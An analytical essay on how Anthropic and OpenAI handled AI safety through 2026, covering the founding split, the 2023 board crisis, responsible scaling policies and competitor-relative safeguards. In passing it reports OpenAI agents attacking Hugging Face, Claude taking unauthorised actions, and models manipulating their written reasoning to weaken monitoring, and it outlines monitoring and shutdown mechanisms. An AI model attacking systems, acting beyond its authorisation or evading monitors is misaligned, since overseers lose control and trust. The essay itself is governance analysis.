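Seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela announced the company in 2021. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao describes the founders' split from OpenAI as a fundamental disagreement with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation.

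The disagreement was also about Altman. Amodei thought Altman had not been open about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and that he told people what they wanted to hear until it was too late for them to object. Many executives behave this way, but Amodei believed it could put humanity at risk when the person doing it was building AGI. Hao writes that Anthropic then built its reputation on the contrast with OpenAI, as the principled company that put safety first.

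None of this was an objection to building powerful AI. In April 2018, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that much of OpenAI's research was "about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities". He named safety as one of OpenAI's contributions, alongside new algorithms and a system that could beat human champions at a video game. Hao describes Amodei as wanting to speed up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. That policy would let a company study dangerous models before the public depends on them. It would also push the frontier forward, and rivals would respond even if the company released nothing for a while.

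Anthropic's reasoning resembles Altman's in 2015, with OpenAI in place of Google. Hao is scathing about both sides of the split. She thinks the people warning of catastrophe and the people promising abundance both treat AGI as increasingly inevitable and claim the moral authority to control its development themselves.

### Who would be in charge without them

Whether any of this made the world safer depends on what would have happened if these people had stayed out of the industry. Their defenders say the leading labs would then be Google's, Meta's and perhaps Nvidia's, run by people who call AI risk science fiction. Zuckerberg's "more hysterical" remark is typical of that view. Campaigners for AI regulation often cite the warnings of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, which would carry less weight if the three didn't run AI labs. Safety researchers would also find it harder to access the most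 capable models or get their methods used.

Altman expected that running a lab would help him argue for AI regulation. In June 2015 he was planning a public letter in favour of it, and he suggested to Musk that they wait to release the letter until the lab was running. He could then write as someone building the technology, and he thought more people would support the letter.

Critics reply that the industry might have come to worry about existential risk anyway. Well-known AI scientists had already heard the arguments, and on this view the GPT models made them take those arguments seriously. If somebody else had built equally capable models later, the scientists would have been just as alarmed, and the public could have sided with them against the companies. Some critics add that chief executives who warn of extinction while raising money to build the technology make the warning easier to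 dismiss.

Hao's history gives the critics some support. She reports that the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 convinced many people that AI risk was urgent. Estimated funding for AI safety research connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, rose above $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, from an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. But much of the increase came from two funders who already accepted the movement's ideas, and one of them had made his fortune in cryptocurrency during those years. So the figures show that better models moved people who were already sympathetic, but they are much weaker evidence about what would have persuaded executives at Google or Meta.

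China is another imperfect comparison. Its labs have also built capable models, but their leaders have said relatively little about catastrophe, which is weak evidence against the idea that impressive models are enough to make executives speak up.

### Whether they sped up the race

The strongest criticism of Anthropic's founders is about their earlier work at OpenAI. Amodei and several other founders led the scaling of the GPT models there, training much larger versions of a similar design on more data. They also studied scaling laws, the regular patterns in how a model improves as its size, data and computing power increase. Companies could use these laws to predict roughly what their money would buy, which gave them a reason to spend far more. Critics say that without this work there might have been no ChatGPT, and therefore no race of the kind that followed.

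Hao finds it ironic that scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) all began as AI safety projects and together became the basis of OpenAI's commercial success. Many of the people who had worried most about AI felt that Altman had turned their work against its purpose. Their concern for safety was real, but it didn't determine how the company used their work.

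One reply is that somebody else would have done it. OpenAI's emails partly support this. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he noted that Google had used a hundred times more computing power than usual to improve the design of one system. In January 2018 Karpathy suspected that enough computing power might be all that AGI required. So people who never joined Anthropic were already thinking about scale, and Google had the computing power to pursue it.

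But they were not all planning to scale up language models. That same month, Brockman described self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other in games, as OpenAI's most credible path to AGI. The previous summer, Sutskever had forecast that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. Scaling was a common idea by 2018, but the decision to spend heavily on scaling up text prediction was less obvious, and Anthropic's founders may have brought it forward by a year or more.

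Some defenders of the labs also argue that speeding up AI progress was good for safety. They concede that GPT-3 brought powerful AI closer without any direct safety benefit, but think it was still better for GPT-3 to arrive early. Chips keep improving whether or not anyone trains a large language model on them. If scaling had started later, companies could have gone from weak models to dangerous ones much faster, because the hardware would have been ready. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

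| Scenario | Scaling starts | Models become dangerous | Years to study weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start | Year 0 | Year 10 | 10 |
| Late start, chips improve as before | Year 8 | Year 12 | 4 |
| Late start, chips improve more slowly | Year 8 | Year 16 | 8 |

In the second row, starting late delays the danger by two years but loses six years of experience with weaker models. The third row reflects the critics' answer that progress in chips depended partly on the labs. Success with language models led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest far more in AI hardware. Without that boom, the hardware would have been less advanced when scaling began. Starting late would then delay the danger by six years and lose only two years of experience.

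Which row is better also depends on how people expect the safety problem to be solved. Researchers who think they can make AI safe by testing and correcting real models want as many years as possible with weaker ones. Researchers who think safety needs a theoretical breakthrough, unrelated to current models, want more time before AI becomes dangerous. Some critics believe that nobody can control a fully autonomous AI in the long run, so they see no benefit in an early start. People who agree about what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI can therefore still disagree about whether it helped.

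Brockman's email of January 2018 shows how much the original case for leading depended on optimism about safety. He wrote that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he had been right, taking the lead quickly would have been a good bet, because a safety method would have been ready before the dangerous models. Almost nine years later, models have improved enormously, but methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect.

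### The missing evidence

Google's internal plans from about 2018 to 2022 would be the most useful evidence on timing. If Google had already intended to train and release a model like GPT-3 within a few months, OpenAI's work changed little. If Google was years from doing so, or meant to keep such a model private, the critics' case is much stronger. Chipmakers' investment plans from before ChatGPT would help show which of the two late-start rows is more accurate.

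Evidence about attitudes is harder to find. Even if lab leaders who began as sceptics changed their minds as models improved, the cause could be either the models or the years of warnings they have heard from OpenAI and Anthropic. A sceptic who explained in private what had changed his mind would be better evidence than any number of public statements.

The claim that founding Anthropic sped up the race is plausible even if GPT-3 would have appeared on schedule without the founders' earlier work at OpenAI. Their departure took talented people out of OpenAI, which may have slowed it down for a time, but it also gave OpenAI a new competitor with similar skills. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spreading the same resources over more firms increases the risk. Anthropic also attracted a great deal of money that might not otherwise have gone into AI.

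## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026: attitudes that changed inside one lab

The people running a leading lab can change while the lab keeps its lead. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, appointed two others in turn and reinstated the first, within five days. GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market throughout. In the earlier sum, OpenAI's chance of leading, $p_i$, could have stayed the same while the risk if it led, $r_i$, changed with the people in charge.

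### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. In a public statement they wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day.

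Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, November 19, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened in a letter to follow the two men unless the board reinstated them and resigned. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the evening. Sutskever also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI, and Microsoft's technology chief soon promised to match their pay.

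Late on November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

The evidence is mixed on whether the board fired Altman because of a dispute over AI safety. A few weeks earlier, he had objected to a paper, co-written by Toner, that compared the release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. But Shear said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board couldn't have known how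 carefully the company was working, however seriously its members took the risks.

Two of the three researchers who resigned with Brockman worked on AI risk or later warned about it. Aleksander Madry led the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. Jakub Pachocki later replaced Sutskever as chief scientist and in 2026 wrote one of the gravest warnings to come from any lab.

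### Who controlled the lab

The board had the formal power to dismiss anyone, but the company depended on staff who could leave and on Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. Nadella said Microsoft already had the rights it needed to carry on with OpenAI's technology. If the staff had moved there, Microsoft would have had the people, the chips and the models, and a large listed company with no nonprofit above it could have become the leading lab within months. OpenAI's Charter, which promises to stop competing with a safer project, would not have bound the new lab.

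Within four days of Sam Altman's dismissal, more than 90% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Besides loyalty, they had a financial reason to sign, because an investor was about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Many reportedly did not want to work for Microsoft, so some might have stayed if the board had not given in.

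That same weekend, the board approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Sutskever confirmed in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that there had been a merger proposal. Within a few days, control of the leading lab might have passed to Microsoft or to the people who had left OpenAI because they distrusted its leadership, and a forecast based on model scores or chip orders would have missed both possibilities.

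### The promise of a fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI made its most concrete promise about existential risk. It set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it didn't cover computing power that OpenAI bought later. If the company's total computing power tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), the promised portion would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

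But Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

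Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, followed in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that month that about half of the thirty or so people working there on the dangers of AGI had left. These departures probably made OpenAI less careful and Anthropic more so, widening the gap between them. The industry as a whole may have lost little expertise, but that matters little if OpenAI is ahead at the decisive time.

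OpenAI also loosened its rules for releasing models. It had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after a revision in April 2025, the company would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. The change still resembles the 2013 race model, in which a leader has to lower its safety level when the lab behind it takes no precautions. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice of its internal safety group, and a board committee oversees the process.

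Altman's public position on regulation shifted over the same period. In May 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

### What the nonprofit kept

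In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have to balance a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Former employees objected, and OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

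OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors may consider only the mission. In return, the change removed the limit on investors' profits, which would have sent everything above a fixed multiple of their investment to the nonprofit.

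That is more than the 2024 plan offered, and the safety committee's power could matter a great deal. But in 2023 the nonprofit's board had more direct authority over the chief executive and still had to reverse its decision within a week. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if the Foundation overruled the company, they would mostly be overruling their own decisions. The company also depends more on outside money than it did in 2023. SoftBank, one of its largest investors, had reserved the right to cut its investment by billions if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025.

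### The turn towards caution in 2026

OpenAI began to move the other way after two events in the summer of 2026. One was its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The other came on August 7, when the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next major model, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI then had to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

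OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Until then it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models and internal use of those models. Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

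The delay to Astra itself was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with extra safeguards two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

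On September 6 the chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI to do what people would consider right, including in situations its training didn't cover. He describes two main ways to train for it. Developers can reward good behaviour, which works well on average but depends on the situations they thought to include. They can also build on the examples of good conduct in the text a model first learned from, but later training on very hard tasks can teach the model to bend its good principles to reach a goal.

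OpenAI checks whether either method has worked mainly by reading the model's written reasoning. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable because newer models can manipulate their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. These specific admissions about his own company's methods are harder to dismiss as marketing than a general warning about extinction.

His essay also contains the old argument for staying in front. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He doesn't think greatly speeding up AI research is the right choice for the field as a whole, and he wants governments to coordinate on future development.

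OpenAI also began to publish its failures more systematically. On September 16 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set rules for investigating and disclosing cases where models behave in ways nobody intended, and came with six reports. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, by Fortune's count. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI let researchers from four outside organisations, including METR, work inside the company in November.

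The new safety framework followed on November 18. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the safeguards into three stages: research, use inside the company, and release to the public. During research, models train in environments cut off from the internet, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research process to stop, and the model's output then has to end within 35 seconds, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. These measures respond directly to the Hugging Face attack and extend the company's precautions to the period before release.

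### Whether the motive was commercial

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, thinks OpenAI's lobbying is a better guide to its views than its essays are. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that technology firms have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. That is awkward for Pachocki, who recommends mandatory safety standards and suggests outside auditors as one way to enforce them. OpenAI's voluntary outside assessments are useful, but the company can end them.

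Others point to the company's finances. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that Altman was discussing a safety pause with staff while OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position might have wanted to train less anyway. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The Financial Times reported that it had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, to streamline itself before the sale. OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk.

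Some critics find the commitments too vague. In their November 30 post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI replies that it is doing things no government has yet required. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that he would prefer a formal policy for reporting serious incidents and that the lack of one was "the big issue". About a week later, the company published its disclosure framework.

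The measures with commercial downsides are the best evidence against a purely commercial motive. A shortage of chips could explain a pause in training, but not monitoring that uses 20% more computing power. A list of rogue agents is not an obvious way to attract investors either, though some disclosure might reassure regulators. OpenAI also delayed a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised security concerns, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The motives were probably mixed. A company that expects to sell its products for years has a financial reason to avoid another attack like the one on Hugging Face. It will take real precautions for that reason, but only up to the point where they cost more than the accidents they prevent. Preventing an existential catastrophe could require much more than that.

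### How long an attitude lasts

OpenAI's leaders warned about AI throughout these years. Their stated beliefs changed less than the company's conduct, so reading only their warnings can make the lab look consistently concerned. Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. He was already worried then, but the company spent the next two years loosening its commitments.

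People within the company also hold different views. Altman said in November 2026 that he and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Some employees are more worried than either man. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the models can do and how well people can control them. Parekh, summarising that report, adds that some insiders fear their executives will choose profit over safety. A promotion, a resignation or a boardroom fight could change which of these views guides the company.

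The invented risks from the earlier table, 10% for the concerned leader A, 12% for the runner-up B and 20% for the dismissive lab C, give a sense of how much this matters. Suppose A might become as dismissive as C before the decisive time, with probability $q$. Its expected risk is then

$$10\% \times (1 - q) + 20\% \times q.$$

At $q = 20\%$, A's expected risk is 12%, the same as B's. If B is just as likely to change in the same way, A is still safer, but by less. With $q = 30\%$ for both, A's expected risk is 13% and B's is 14.4%, a gap of 1.4 points instead of 2. We can't determine the true value of $q$ from three years at one company, but OpenAI's history makes 20% seem low for a plan that has to work several years from now.

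Labs can also become more careful, as OpenAI did in 2026. An attack by its agents on another company and a model that crossed a danger threshold appear to have influenced it more than years of argument. If dangerous models make any lab cautious, a lab that dismisses existential risk might also change after taking the lead, and the leading lab's original attitude would matter less. But OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the attack, and if a lab's first failure were irreversible, tightening monitoring afterward would be too late.

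OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, weeks after the board crisis, has outlasted the team. The company later weakened the rules, but a later version still required it to slow work on Astra in August 2026. Some of these commitments now have legal force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A new chief executive could still weaken OpenAI's framework, but the company would have to publish any major change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

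## What Anthropic did with its lead in 2026

Anthropic was several months ahead of its rivals early in 2026, according to its chief executive. The company had long argued that a careful lab in that position could make the whole industry safer. Its actions after that are the most direct test so far of whether a leading lab that takes existential risk seriously behaves differently from any other leading lab.

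### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he expects one company's safety work to influence the rest of the industry. When Anthropic publishes a safety method, other companies can adopt it. Responsible practices attract good researchers, so rivals have to match those practices to compete for staff. When a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can oversee the industry better. He distinguishes a race to the top from a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

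Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

This is believable, since every lab wants the same few researchers, but Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one. It should work better for things a job candidate can see, such as a published policy, than for things like how securely a company stores its models.

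Amodei thinks the leader can do more to raise other labs' standards, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zarkesh says Anthropic once meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, but later came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Amodei also says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't first. If he is right, Anthropic would keep some of its influence after losing the lead, and the case for staying first is weaker than the case for staying close.

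The best evidence that rivals copy Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published it in September 2023, the first document of its kind, and OpenAI published its own version three months later. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies now have one. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these documents. Governments had also pressed companies to write them, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Writing a policy is also much easier than following one when doing so hurts the company.

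### What it gave up

In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. He announced more in his November essay. The table lists those most relevant to catastrophic risk, along with a staff reassignment that Anthropic disclosed in September.

| Decision | When | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law | 2025 | Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed |
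| Strict biological safeguards | Throughout the year | Rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic |
| Mythos-class models kept from general release | February to June | About four months |
| Product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Disclosed September 1 | About 150 people |
| Outside evaluators embedded in the company | Promised in the autumn, since begun | Access like an employee's |
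| Pretraining of the next model delayed | November to January | At least six weeks |
| Wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Announced November 30 | 14 days |

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the Mythos models. Amodei estimated that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company gave up months of sales of a product nobody else could match, but this didn't necessarily slow its research, since a lab can keep using a model it hasn't released.

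OpenAI's shorter delay to Astra fits the idea of a race to the top. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports that both companies now release some models to selected partners first. But OpenAI's own framework already required it to slow down, so it may not have been copying anyone.

The Mythos delay gave defenders a limited head start, because a leading lab can decide when to release its own model but can't stop others from building a similar one. In October, about eight months after Anthropic first had the Mythos models, it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

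The biological safeguards fit Amodei's theory less easily. He says Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, and that its filters are strict enough for biologists to joke about them. But if rivals can win customers by pointing to looser filters, they benefit commercially from being less cautious. The same may happen in politics. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI stopped supporting chip export controls while Anthropic continued to back them.

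SB 53 requires Anthropic and its large competitors to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The law spreads this practice more reliably than the preferences of job candidates do, because competitors don't have to choose to copy Anthropic. Amodei says the company played a key role in the law at a time when regulation was very unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. The law adds little burden for a company that already publishes a framework, so Anthropic gave up less by supporting it than by delaying Mythos.

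Embedded evaluators are the clearest recent case of others moving in the same direction as Anthropic. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in an autumn essay, without waiting for other companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence then recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and OpenAI's embedded assessments followed in November. OpenAI had its own reasons to act after the Hugging Face attack, and the Accord may have influenced it more than Anthropic's example did. Still, a practice that the leading lab adopted voluntarily became close to a norm within a few months.

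### The training delay

Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model for six weeks to improve alignment and the security of its model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

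Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to work that included alignment. The models it already sold stayed available.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the time and chips on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an insider would probably expose a sham. The transfers of reinforcement learning staff are better evidence that the pause was real, because a company moving on to later stages of training would want those staff to stay where they were.

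The timing of the delay can be read in two ways. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19 after raising $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei told new shareholders that the next product would be late. But the company had just raised enough money to easily afford a six-week delay.

It is too early to tell whether a rival will copy the delay. Gangwar (2026) raised that question in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* the day after the announcement. OpenAI had earlier paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in response to a danger it had found in its own model.

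Gangwar also reports the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future ones. We can estimate what this costs. Suppose the new model makes capability research $k$ times as fast as the old one did. During the wait, researchers continue with the old model, so at the new model's pace they lose

$$14\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) \text{ days}.$$

If the new model is 20% faster, so that $k = 1.2$, each wait sets the lab back a little over two days. If it is twice as fast, the setback is seven days, and if it is five times as fast, about eleven. The setback is therefore small as long as each model is only a modest improvement. It becomes large if AI starts to speed up its own development sharply, which is when two weeks of checking would be most valuable and the lab would be most tempted to skip it.

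Anthropic's September measures had a different cause. Axios reports that they followed incidents in which Claude took unauthorised actions. The company paused some training and the development of new product features, and moved teams to security work. Each of those teams had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns at that time were a good first step but "ad hoc". He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

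### The promise to stop

In February 2026, while it was holding back Mythos, Anthropic removed its most important promise about stopping. The earlier policy committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter measures are in the second category. The April version says of these industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

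| Version | On stopping | When Anthropic could relax its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | The same | If another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause | Existing safeguards stay, but most stricter ones are only recommendations for the industry |

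The middle row weakens the charge that Anthropic suddenly abandoned a firm promise. Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, point out that a footnote had made the commitments conditional since 2024. But few people seem to have read them that way. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the new version, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had definitely not described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

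Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Decker's argument for keeping a lead is now part of company policy. Yet Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of pressure from less careful rivals.

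The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because it would then have to adopt very burdensome safeguards or stop. Under the new policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a list of safety goals, though it says these are not hard commitments.

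Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they say a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and that a report with an admission of unacceptable risk and a justification for going ahead wouldn't provoke the same reaction. They also think that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

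Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused anyway. The company wanted stronger security before pretraining. This is related to protecting its models from theft by governments, a measure it had moved from its commitments to its recommendations. The pause is good evidence that the policy change didn't mean Anthropic had become less concerned. But it doesn't make the promise redundant, because Anthropic chose the date and length of this delay, and the promise was meant for a time when stopping would be much more expensive and the company would rather not.

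### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Other companies besides Anthropic also made their safeguards depend on their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of the company's models relative to its competitors' models.

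| Company | Introduced | What the framework allowed or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones (since replaced) |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adjust security if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treat a model as critical only if a catastrophe wouldn't happen without that particular model |
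| Microsoft | February 2025 | Consider what a model adds to tools already available, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Consider what a model adds to existing research and tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Lower safeguards if a rival has a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones |

These clauses are based on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. The argument is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, a second company protects nobody by guarding its own. OpenAI attached the most conditions to its clause, including a requirement that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

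Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can judge this reliably. It would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival guards it, and companies struggle to assess even their own models. A terrorist may also not know about the rival's model, or may do more damage by using both models. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more people.

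The argument is weakest for loss of control, which matters most for existential risk. Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

$$1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%,$$

almost twice as high as with one. The rival's carelessness doesn't use up the risk, so a company that copies it adds a danger of its own.

Even if every company judged correctly, standards could still fall, because a single careless lab could lead all the others to relax theirs to avoid a disadvantage. OpenAI's condition would slow this decline but not prevent it, since a company that stays only slightly safer than the worst lab would still lower its standards as that lab's fell.

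Standards could also slip so gradually that nobody notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six companies relaxes one safeguard a year, and each relaxation adds 0.3 percentage points to the total risk. Each decision looks negligible, but together they add 5.4 points in three years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the same worry about collective weakening. It also finds that measures against loss of control are still very underdeveloped, so companies may be lowering standards that were already low.

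The dates in the table complicate the argument for a race to the top. Anthropic published the first safety framework, but it was also the first of these six companies to adopt a broad clause of this kind. The other five had similar clauses within about six months. Williams and colleagues don't claim that the others copied Anthropic, and each had its own commercial reasons. But if companies follow the leader when it tightens its rules, they may also follow when it loosens them. A lab that wants credit for its influence on other companies' rules therefore has to accept some blame when those rules get weaker.

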